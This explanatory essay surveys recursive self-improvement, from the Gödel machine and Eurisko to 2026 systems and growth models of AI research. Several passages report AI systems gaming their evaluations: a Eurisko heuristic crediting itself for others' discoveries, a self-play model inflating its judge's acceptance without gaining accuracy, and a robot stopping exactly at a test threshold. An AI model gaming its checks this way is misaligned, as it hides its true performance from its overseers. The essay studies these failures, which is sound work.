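Yampolskiy describes two ways a program might discover improvements to itself. It could search through possible programs for one it can prove is better, or it could have enough scientific skill to engineer and test its own replacement. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes in *Gödel Machines* (2003), takes the first approach. It can rewrite any part of its code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

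The machine runs for a limited number of steps and receives numerical rewards as it runs. Its utility *u* is the expected total reward from now until the end. One part of the initial program deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. Another part searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. They describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and costs, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. Since the axioms cover the machine's own code, it can prove theorems about its own future behaviour.

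The proof searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each technique has a probability *P* fixed in advance, and longer ones have lower probabilities. In round *i* the searcher runs every technique with a probability of at least $2^{-i}$ and allows it $2^i P$ steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in round 3 and 128 in round 10, when a technique with a probability of 1/1,024 gets its first. A technique can extend a proof only through a few instructions that apply the axioms and the rules of inference, so it can't insert an invalid step.

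A technique also proposes a particular rewrite. The machine carries out the rewrite once it has a proof that, at some time *t*,

$$u(\text{switch at } t) > u(\text{carry on at } t)$$

According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, a rewrite that meets this condition is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another, because the value of carrying on already includes everything the searcher might find later. Suppose the machine has 100 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 per step but delete the proof searcher, so switching is worth 200. If the searcher would take ten more steps to find a rewrite that earns 3 per step, carrying on is worth 10 + 270 = 280. The condition is then false, so a machine with consistent axioms can't prove it and doesn't switch. If the first rewrite left the searcher running at full speed, switching would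 be worth 20 + 270 = 290, and the machine would have good reason to switch.

This avoids the problem with stacks of tuning loops, where nothing tunes the top loop. The proof searcher is part of the code that the machine can rewrite, and a proof that a rewrite is useful already accounts for its effect on later rewrites. Even the utility function is open to change, but it is well protected because the machine must first prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

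However, the theorem guarantees the best choice only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This isn't convincing, because engineers constantly adopt changes that did well in tests without proving anything about them. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's paper on a later design, calls the demand for proof an impractical assumption.

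The theorem also doesn't specify how soon a rewrite will come. Schmidhuber shows separately that if some technique could find a proof in a certain number of steps, the initial searcher needs at most a constant multiple of that number. But the constant depends on 1/*P*, which can be enormous. If a technique consists of fifty instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, *P* is $10^{-50}$ and the searcher may need around $10^{50}$ times as many steps as the technique.

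Schmidhuber answers that the machine can speed up its own searcher, whereas earlier methods could never reduce their constants. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the little time the change takes. That may be right, but the original, slow searcher has to find the first such proof. Schmidhuber also concedes that in some cases no useful rewrite is provable, and that usually nobody knows in advance whether one is.

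A Gödel machine could make an optimal rewrite and still fail the successor test. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Its design permits strong self-improvement but doesn't ensure it, because the machine maximises reward rather than its ability to build successors.

### Eurisko

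Twenty years before the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that improved itself by trial and error. His earlier program, AM, explored elementary mathematics by making small changes to code that defined mathematical concepts. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose what to try and what to keep. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalls that AM made superintelligent machines seem imminent when it appeared in 1976, but that no generation of automated mathematicians followed. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute AM's limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

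The obvious remedy was to have a program study heuristics as well. *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper by Lenat, described the result. Eurisko stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so its heuristics could work on heuristics just as they worked on numbers or sets. For example, one heuristic was to generalise anything that had often been useful. Eurisko applied it to another heuristic, replacing an "and" in that heuristic's conditions with an "or". The new version seemed relevant much more often but never actually was, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One that survived was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

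After about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko had evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics. It did better in a war game that involved designing a fleet of spaceships. It won a national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, won again in 1982 with a different fleet. One heuristic from the first year, that the best design is usually nearly but not quite extreme, quickly led it to a ship that played a key role in the second win. This is some evidence that Eurisko had become better at improving its designs. But Lenat doesn't report running the second search without the old heuristics, the comparison the successor test requires.

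Eurisko's improvement was also indirect. Each morning Lenat went through the night's results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He split the credit for the tournament win 60–40 in his own favour and added that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone.

Lenat presented Eurisko as a success, but he also recorded where it got stuck. It found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. He stored its control code in a form it could edit, but its edits always caused bugs. It also did not start a lasting chain of improvements, since in 2015 Yampolskiy still knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

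Lenat suggested that so many great minds had already explored elementary mathematics that little remained for a shallow search to find. If so, Eurisko ran out of easy discoveries. He also suggested that he had organised its mathematical knowledge too rigidly, which is part of a wider explanation about representation. AM had worked well because it used Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics, so small changes to the code often produced sensible new concepts. Similar changes to heuristics written in Lisp almost always produced rubbish. Lenat had to design a new language for heuristics, in which small changes were usually meaningful. Haase concludes that discovery programs need this close link between form and meaning. If he is right, a program would stall whenever it reached ideas that its language expressed badly. Eurisko could extend its own language, but it rarely did.

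A third explanation is that Eurisko evaluated its own work poorly. One of its first new heuristics quickly earned nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that it waited for another rule to make a promising discovery, then listed itself as one of the discoverers. Eurisko's rules could have changed any safeguard he added, so he eventually put a small core of code beyond their reach. Evaluation was also slow, because a heuristic might have to produce a dozen concepts before Eurisko could judge it. Without Lenat's morning reviews, the scores might soon have reflected little of the heuristics' usefulness.

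The results don't clearly favour any of these explanations. Eurisko did well in fleet design and three-dimensional chip design, which few people had explored, and less well in mathematics, as we would expect if it had run out of easy discoveries. But Lenat had added 146 concepts by hand for the war game, so good representation could explain Eurisko's success there equally well. An unexplored field with a poor representation would have been a better test.

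### What people meant by the term in 2026

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread rapidly on social media in June 2026, after Anthropic's report on its own productivity, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. In a note on the rival definitions, METR interprets the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as counting any feedback from AI models to their own improvement, and Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, as requiring enough feedback to make growth faster than exponential. It interprets Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's report, as requiring full autonomy.

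Clark himself used the term in more than one way. In an issue of his newsletter from the same month, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), he distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories begin to see a compounding speed-up in productivity.

How to classify Anthropic in mid-2026 depends on which of these definitions is used. Its model Claude was writing 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its coding tool, and each employee was producing about eight times as much code.

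| Definition | Was this recursive self-improvement? |
|---|---|
| Any feedback (Karpathy) | Yes, because Claude was helping to develop later versions of Claude |
| Compounding speed-up (Clark's prosaic version) | Perhaps, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more research |
| Faster-than-exponential growth (Lambert) | Probably not, by the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues |
| Full autonomy (Favaro and Clark, and Clark's maximalist version) | No, by Anthropic's own account |
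| Strong self-improvement (Yampolskiy) | Not direct; whether it was indirect depends on the successor test |

The estimate behind the third answer is rough. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, though they think it is rising.

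Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. A fully automated laboratory whose progress was slowing down would meet Favaro and Clark's definition but not Lambert's. A laboratory staffed by people could meet only Lambert's if its AI tools made them productive enough.

Cunningham and colleagues set aside the term "recursive self-improvement" partly because its broadest definition would cover almost any technology in human history, since people have always used tools to make better tools. They also find that writers assume that full automation of research guarantees acceleration, so they define the two separately. They call AI research automatable once AI can make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Even then, slow adoption or regulation might keep people in their jobs.

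Their own question, whether an acceleration can sustain itself, is better suited to forecasting because researchers can try to estimate the quantity involved. But it doesn't distinguish a laboratory that runs its old method faster from one that has invented a new method, if both have the same effect on the rate of progress. Telling them apart still requires looking at how the improver works.

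## Which existing AI systems improve their own improver

Several AI systems now rewrite the code they use to rewrite code, and their developers often call this recursive self-improvement. Few developers have checked whether the new code is a better improver than the old. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 experimental studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Of these 90, 26 claim a better improver, but only 4 ran the full successor test, which starts an earlier and a later improver from the same program with the same budget.

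Most of the others did compare something. Three studies used the same starting program but didn't state that the budgets were equal. Seven ran their whole process twice, once with an improver that could change and once with a frozen one. Nine made some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator, and three made none. The new system did better in 22 of the 23 studies with any comparison, but that count mixes answers to several different questions. (A language model did most of the audit's classifying and made many mistakes. A person independently classified the comparisons of improvers, so these counts are more reliable than the rest.)

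### STOP and the model inside it

One of the four full tests comes from *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), which describes a scaffold that rewrites itself. It begins with a short program, the seed improver, that uses a language model to improve other programs. In each round the current improver receives its own code as the program to improve:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after *t* rounds and *L* is the language model. The function $\hat{u}$ scores an improver by how much it improves solutions to ordinary tasks. *L* and $\hat{u}$ have no subscript *t* because they stay the same in every round.

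STOP relies on the assumption that a program that is good at improving ordinary solutions is probably good at improving improvers too. This assumption is sensible, but choosing a measure of quality for the successor test is still difficult, because $\hat{u}$ evaluates only one generation ahead.

They then gave each round's improver the same held-out tasks and initial solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, the rewritten improver helped when the language model was GPT-4 but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. So STOP passes the successor test with GPT-4 and fails it with the other two, although the loop was the same in each case. Whether the recursion worked depended on the language model, which STOP can't change because it rewrites only the code around it.

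### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also leaves its language model unchanged, but it keeps many versions of itself instead of one. It started with a single coding agent, a language model in a scaffold with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
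2. It uses the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts to propose one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding benchmark. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests changes to existing Python software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent of tasks solved. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features were ordinary good engineering that let agents view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single string, or make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

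Some of this gain may come from picking the highest of many noisy scores. Chen and colleagues consider a system that tries 99 changes, none of which makes any difference, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. They calculate that if the errors in the scores were independent, the system would accept about four changes and report a gain of 2.5 standard deviations, the same figure given earlier for the best of a hundred random candidates. The Polyglot results do look slightly inflated, since the score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but by only 16.5 on the full benchmark.

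However, selection can't explain most of the improvement. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which wasn't used in its development, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. The features also worked with a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

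None of these figures isolates the effect of recursion, because a fixed improver could also have produced a better agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the process with the original agent making every modification. With this fixed improver, the agents improved in the early rounds, but the gains quickly tapered off, and the version with a changing improver finished higher on both benchmarks. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that the improvement was partly recursive.

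This comparison is still not the successor test. Both runs begin with the same agent, so apart from luck, any difference in results must come from letting the improver change. But changing the improver could help even if later improvers are no better than the first. In the full version, many different agents proposed and wrote the modifications, while in the other a single agent made them all. If the single agent kept returning to the same few ideas, variety alone might have helped the full version.

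Chen and colleagues illustrate a second difficulty with two systems that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to system A and 0.8 to system B. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one seems far better, although the two improvers are equally good. In an ordinary run the improver and the program it works on change together, so more data from such runs won't separate their effects.

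A run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the gains would continue past round 80. The line of agents that led to the best one got worse at rounds 4 and 56 before recovering, so a system that kept only improvements would not have found that agent. A version without the archive, which always built on the latest agent, did worse overall.

The language model, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents and the step that turns benchmark logs into a proposal all stayed fixed. People had designed that last step specifically for coding.

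### Successors from 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible because modifying an agent is a coding task, but getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at modifying itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tried to remove this assumption by putting the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes modifications into one program, all of which the system could edit. The language model, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

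The system ran for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write the reward function, or scoring rule, used to train a simulated robot. The table gives median scores over five runs, on test tasks that the search had not used.

| Version | Predicting acceptance | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
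| Fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Editable improver | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros exaggerate the difference in the acceptance column. The original agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, while tossing a coin would have scored about 0.5. Much of the rise to 0.710 therefore came from learning to format answers correctly. The lead over the hand-adapted version wasn't statistically significant. In coding, the editable improver did no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine, scoring 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark compared with the latter's 30.7 per cent.

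A further experiment comes closer to the successor test. The researchers froze improvers that had evolved on these two tasks and gave each one 50 rounds to build agents that grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original improver's median gain was zero, while the evolved ones made substantial gains, even though their earlier tasks were in other fields.

Chen and colleagues don't accept this as a full successor test, because the evolved improver brought its evolved task-solving agent with it and so didn't start from the same program. A version of *Hyperagents* released after their audit found that the improver accounts for nearly all of the benefit. If that result holds up, it answers most of the objection. Zhang and colleagues claim only that improvements to the improver are real and carry over to new fields, not that they accelerate.

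*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest example from 2026 of a system that improves its own improver. The system, MetaRSI, can change a language model's training data, scaffold and weights. A scheduling agent chooses what to change next and can rewrite the instructions for making each kind of change. After each complete cycle, another agent revises the scheduler's instructions.

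The developers tested the updated improver by making two copies of one system and improving one with the original improver and the other with the updated one, using the same budget and hidden test data. Chen and colleagues report that the original added 4.9 points and the updated version 7.2, nearly 50% more. This is the comparison the successor test requires, but the result comes from the developers' own preprint and covers only one step from one improver to another, while strong self-improvement requires several.

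MetaRSI also has a fixed top level. Tan and colleagues write that the agent that revises the scheduler "is not itself revised". No agent can edit the evaluator or the rule for releasing a new version either. The design is therefore the stack of tuning loops described earlier with more levels. The fixed top level doesn't reduce the 2.3-point advantage, but it may limit how often the system can repeat it.

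A test of AIDE², another system in the audit, was less successful. AIDE² discovered a new agent, and its developers compared how well this agent and a human-designed one worked as improvers. Each agent had three runs from the same starting point. The two finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another approach, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects agents using a measure of how well their whole line of descent performs. This is close to what the successor test measures. But it doesn't guarantee agents that do better on unfamiliar work. When the developers of a rival system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, ran it for comparison, the scaffold it produced lost 3.4 points on a harder benchmark that the search hadn't used.

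### Improving the machinery of AI development

A system can contribute to its successor without changing its own code. AlphaEvolve, which Google introduced in 2025, is essentially genetic programming with changes proposed by language models instead of random mutation. An automatic evaluator scores the results.

Google has applied AlphaEvolve to its own AI infrastructure. AlphaEvolve found faster kernels (small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip) for multiplying matrices, better ways to schedule work in data centres, and ways to simplify the circuits of AI chips. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development.

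When an AI system speeds up a kernel, AI development can speed up by much less. Suppose a kernel takes up a tenth of a model's training time and AlphaEvolve makes it run 25 per cent faster. The kernel then needs four fifths of its former time, so the whole training run becomes 2 per cent shorter. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 10 per cent. Each speed-up also reduces the kernel's share of the training time, so the next 25 per cent speed-up saves less.

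AlphaEvolve is fixed-framework optimisation because its evaluator and search procedure stay the same while it works. But if the improver is Google as a whole, it could achieve real but modest self-improvement indirectly. With faster kernels, Google can train a slightly better model using the same staff and chips, and that model could drive a later version of AlphaEvolve.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, works on training code instead of kernels. An AI agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs the training, and keeps the edit if the resulting model scores better. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports 700 overnight experiments. By the calculation used for the 99 changes above, a loop that tried 700 worthless edits would still accept about six, so without retesting, some accepted edits may be flukes.

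In Autoresearch, an agent makes edits that improve a small model, which takes no part in the editing, while the agent itself stays the same. The system is therefore less recursive than it looks. It would improve its own improver only if someone used the discoveries to train the next version of the agent. The discoveries would also have to work at a far larger scale, which experiments on a small model can't establish.

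A-Evolve-Training automated a larger share of the process. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, it ran the later training of a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks without human intervention. It chose the data and the training recipe, launched the runs and decided what to keep. After four rounds it scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, just behind the best human entry at 0.87.

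Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its leaderboard performance stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. This is the most interesting of the three results because the improver itself changed how it searches. But the leaderboard that exposed the problem came from outside, and people had set the goal. The developers don't present the result as recursive self-improvement.

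### Training on a model's own outputs

Training a model on its own outputs also feeds its work back into the system, this time by changing the weights. In STaR, an early method, a model writes out solutions to problems with known answers. The training program keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, trains the model on them, and repeats the process. A self-rewarding model also scores its own responses, so training changes both its answers and its scoring. In self-play, the model may set the problems too. R-Zero, for instance, trains one copy of a model to pose problems that another copy can only just solve.

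Chen and colleagues' survey calls self-rewarding models the first widely noted case of a genuinely recursive training loop, because the source of the training signal improves along with the model. These models fit Yampolskiy's definition less well, since the algorithm that adjusts the weights never changes. SPIN trains a model against its own previous version, and its designers proved that it converges on the distribution of its original training data. The model can therefore learn to imitate that data more closely, but the training does not push it beyond that.

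The known danger is model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs gradually stops producing the rare ones. If 1 per cent of a model's solutions use an unusual but valid method, and the next model trains on a random 100 of those solutions, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 uses the method. The next model may then never produce it. Real training uses far more examples, but there are also far more kinds of rare output that could disappear this way.

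A model that judges its own outputs can also become better at convincing the judge without improving at the task. In a self-play experiment by Zhou, which the audit describes, the share of outputs that the model's own judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while their true accuracy stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, so adding a second AI judge would not have been enough to catch them.

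Accurate scoring doesn't prevent every failure either. The survey cites work by Lin in which models trained on code improved and then collapsed, sometimes to a success rate near zero, even though the reward was based on checking the answers. Other loops run out of gains. ECG-RSI, a system in the audit, cut its error rate on its own feedback data from 39.6 to 21.3 per cent over three rounds. On outside benchmarks, its successive gains were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and scores fell on three of the seven benchmarks in the last round.

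Theorists and engineers disagree about how serious collapse is, but their positions are compatible. Pure closed loops do seem to degrade, and developers can avoid them by mixing in human data, test results or other outside information. In an experiment called the Mirror Loop, models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent. After a single outside check in the third round, the amount rose again. The survey found no work that establishes how little outside information would be enough, and how long such a loop could run depends on that amount.

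### How much depends on the verifier

The survey by Chen and colleagues sorts systems by what they improve and how far the loop is closed. A system may improve its behaviour in use, its weights, its evaluator, or the research process itself. In the least closed loops, a person reviews each change. In partly closed loops, an automatic signal replaces that review and people audit the results. In fully closed loops, the system validates its own changes with no human review. Nearly all of the work they surveyed still has a person in the loop or auditing it.

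They also rank the signals that a system can use to judge its own changes.

- **Formal verifiers**, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, never accept a false result if they work properly.
- **Execution feedback**, such as running a program against tests, is reliable but incomplete, because a wrong program can pass.
- **Learned judges**, such as a second language model, are only as good as their own training.
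- **Intrinsic signals**, such as the model's confidence in its answer, are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

The survey's main finding is that the strength of self-improvement tracks this ranking. AlphaEvolve works at the top two levels, while automated scientists whose papers need human judgement produce much less reliable results. The survey presents this as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, and one person checked how its papers were classified.

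Tan and colleagues counted 55 working improvement loops across 22 fields. Of these, 53 were in fields where a test, a simulation or the reproduction of a known result could settle whether an answer was right. Fields where answers were harder to check had fewer loops, with a correlation of −0.75. In the 17 fields where they could also measure how capable models were, the correlation was −0.67 after controlling for capability. They did not measure how well the loops work. Researchers tend to build loops where checking is easy, so the correlation may partly reflect what is convenient for them.

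An automatic test doesn't guarantee progress, because the system may pass it in an unintended way. The audit by Chen and colleagues includes a robotics system by Wang that accepted only changes that had passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task. It ran for 123 rounds and never succeeded at its intended job. One test counted the target as reached when the robot came within a certain distance, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance. People also had to repair the system about twice for every new skill it accepted.

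Even in coding, where tests are easy to run, direct evidence about improvers is hard to get, because each trial of the successor test means building a whole program. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this work by assuming that a good coder is a good improver, and STOP avoids it by looking one generation ahead. The audit's figures are consistent with this difficulty, since only 22 per cent of the 90 studies ran their whole loop at least twice and tested the outcomes independently.

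### Where each system belongs

Some placements in the table depend on how much of a system has to change. STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the code around a language model, including their method of improvement. A critic could still exclude them because the model does most of the reasoning and Yampolskiy requires a completely different approach, but that seems too strict. A better reason for doubt is that nobody has shown a long series of rewrites in which each improver beats the one before. The table counts a system as strong self-improvement only if it repeatedly replaces its improving method, and notes where the evidence falls short.

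| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Judge | Level | Is the placement disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's robotics system | Robot skills | The tests, apart from human repairs | Automatic tests | Self-modification without success at its task | Partly; it may have improved at smaller skills |
| AlphaEvolve | Kernels, schedules, circuits | Search procedure, evaluator | Automatic evaluator | Fixed-framework optimisation | Yes; indirect self-improvement if Google is the improver |
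| Autoresearch | Training code of a small model | The agent that edits the code | The small model's score | Fixed-framework optimisation | Only if the discoveries go into the agent's successor |
| A-Evolve-Training | Data, training recipe, its own search policy | Goal set by people | Internal score and public leaderboard | Fixed-framework optimisation | Yes; it changed its search policy once |
| Self-reward and self-play | Weights, and sometimes the judge or the problems | Training algorithm | Known answers, tests or the model itself | Fixed-framework optimisation | Yes; the survey calls self-reward genuinely recursive |
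| MetaRSI | Data, scaffold, weights, scheduler | Top agent, evaluator | Hidden test data | Between the two levels; one successful step | Yes; it has a fixed top and has not repeated the step in a published test |
| STOP | The scaffold that does the improving | Language model, scoring function | Results on ordinary tasks | Strong in design | Yes; it passed with GPT-4 only |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Language model, choice of parents, proposal step | Coding benchmarks | Strong in design | Yes; it has a fixed-improver comparison but no successor test |
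| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the improver | Language model, choice of parents, evaluation | Scores in each field | Strong in design | Yes; the audit rejects its transfer experiment as a full test |

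## When improving the improver makes progress accelerate

A system that keeps replacing its improver with a better one may still slow down, because each round uses up some of the easier improvements. Suppose a system builds a successor that is 10 per cent better, and every later gain is *k* times the one before. With *k* = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 per cent, and so on. Even over infinitely many rounds they add up to only 20 per cent, and with compounding the system levels off at about 1.21 times its starting level.

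| *k* | Level after 10 generations | After 20 generations | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 2.59 | 6.73 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 4.36 | 134 | no limit |

With *k* = 1, every generation gains 10 per cent, so growth is exponential. With *k* = 1.1, the percentage gain rises each generation, so growth is faster than exponential. The difference in results between *k* = 0.9 and *k* = 1.1 is modest after ten generations but enormous after twenty.

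The value of *k* is the factor by which the improver's ability rises each round, divided by the factor by which the difficulty of finding the next improvement rises. Gains grow only if ability rises by the larger factor. Suppose each version is 20 per cent better than its predecessor at finding improvements, but the next improvement is 2.4 times as hard to find. Then *k* is 1.2 divided by 2.4, or 0.5. This system would pass the successor test in every round, but its gains would still shrink towards zero.

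The example leaves out time, so ten generations might take ten years or ten weeks. It also gives no reason for *k* to stay the same. Economists have a more useful equation, in which the difficulty of further progress depends on how advanced the technology already is.

### The Jones law of idea production

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995, in a paper on research and economic growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

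$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, and the left side is its growth rate. *R* is research effort, the amount of research people or machines are doing at a given moment.

The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, the same effort yields half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled. If $\beta$ is negative, discoveries make later ones easier. The constant $\theta$ sets the overall pace.

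With a fixed number of researchers, any positive $\beta$ makes the percentage growth rate of efficiency fall over time. If $\beta$ is 1, efficiency rises by the same amount each year.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* doubles whenever *A* does. (Strictly, this requires software that is cheaper to run. Epoch AI notes that efficiency in training, which is what many of the available data describe, isn't an exact match.) Write *R* = *cA*, where *c* stands for the stock of chips. The law becomes

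$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Each doubling of efficiency now has two effects on the growth rate. The additional researchers multiply it by $2^{\lambda}$, and the harder problems divide it by $2^{\beta}$. Growth speeds up only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. For positive $\beta$, this is the same as

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

The ratio *r* is the returns to research. (In Ord's equation $\dot{A} = kA^{p}$, the exponent *p* is $1 + \lambda - \beta$, so this is also the condition that *p* exceeds 1.)

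Each doubling takes $2^{\beta - \lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | $\lambda - \beta$ = −0.5 | $\lambda - \beta$ = 0 | $\lambda - \beta$ = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
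| Tenth | 272 months | 12 months | 16 days |
| All ten together | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

In the left-hand column each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and in the right-hand column it shrinks by the same factor. The shrinking times form a geometric series whose sum is finite:

$$1 + 0.707 + 0.5 + 0.354 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.707} \approx 3.41$$

Infinitely many doublings would therefore take about 41 months, or 3.4 times as long as the first doubling. All the doublings after the tenth would happen within six weeks. Some limit would apply before then, but the equation doesn't determine whether that would be after four doublings or forty.

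In the slowing case, shown in the left-hand column, efficiency still grows without limit. Under the Jones law, difficulty rises with efficiency, not with the number of attempts, so when progress slows, the problems also get harder more slowly. Each year's percentage gain is smaller than the last, but the ratio between successive gains approaches 1, and their sum has no upper limit. By contrast, a system whose gains halve in every generation never gets past 1.21 times its starting level. Epoch AI calls the slowing case a "fizzle", a term it borrows from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A fizzle could still include a thousandfold improvement, although here it takes 75 years.

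### Exponential growth on a knife-edge

With a fixed stock of chips, steady exponential growth requires $\lambda$ and $\beta$ to be exactly equal, a condition Cunningham and colleagues call a knife-edge. There is no obvious reason for them to match, since $\lambda$ reflects how well researchers work in parallel and $\beta$ reflects how many good ideas remain. Yet computing and many other technologies have improved roughly exponentially for decades.

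They could do so because research effort was also growing. The growth rate in the Jones law stays constant only if the rise in $R^{\lambda}$ cancels the fall in $A^{-\beta}$. If $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of efficiency and effort, this requires

$$\lambda g_R = \beta g_A, \quad \text{so} \quad g_A = r\,g_R$$

To double efficiency every year, a field with *r* = 0.5 must quadruple its research effort every year. A field with *r* = 1 must double it, and one with *r* = 2 must raise it by 41 per cent. Efficiency in all three would follow the same straight line on a logarithmic chart. A smooth record of progress is therefore no evidence about whether progress could sustain itself without more people and chips.

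Cunningham and colleagues cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. AI research staffs and computing budgets have also grown rapidly. If that growth stopped while people still did the research, the Jones law implies that efficiency gains would slow. If AI did all the research, research effort would grow along with efficiency, and progress would speed up or slow down depending on *r*. The old exponential trend would continue on a fixed set of chips only if *r* were exactly 1.

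Researchers can also use the relation $g_A = r\,g_R$ to estimate *r* from past growth, but published estimates for software fall on both sides of 1. If the true value is close to 1, such estimates can't show which side it is on, though the answer makes little difference for some time. If the first doubling takes one year, a thousandfold improvement takes 11.7 years with $\lambda - \beta$ at −0.05 and 8.6 years with it at +0.05. The two paths eventually separate completely, but a forecast of only the first thousandfold improvement could be roughly right even if it put *r* on the wrong side of 1.

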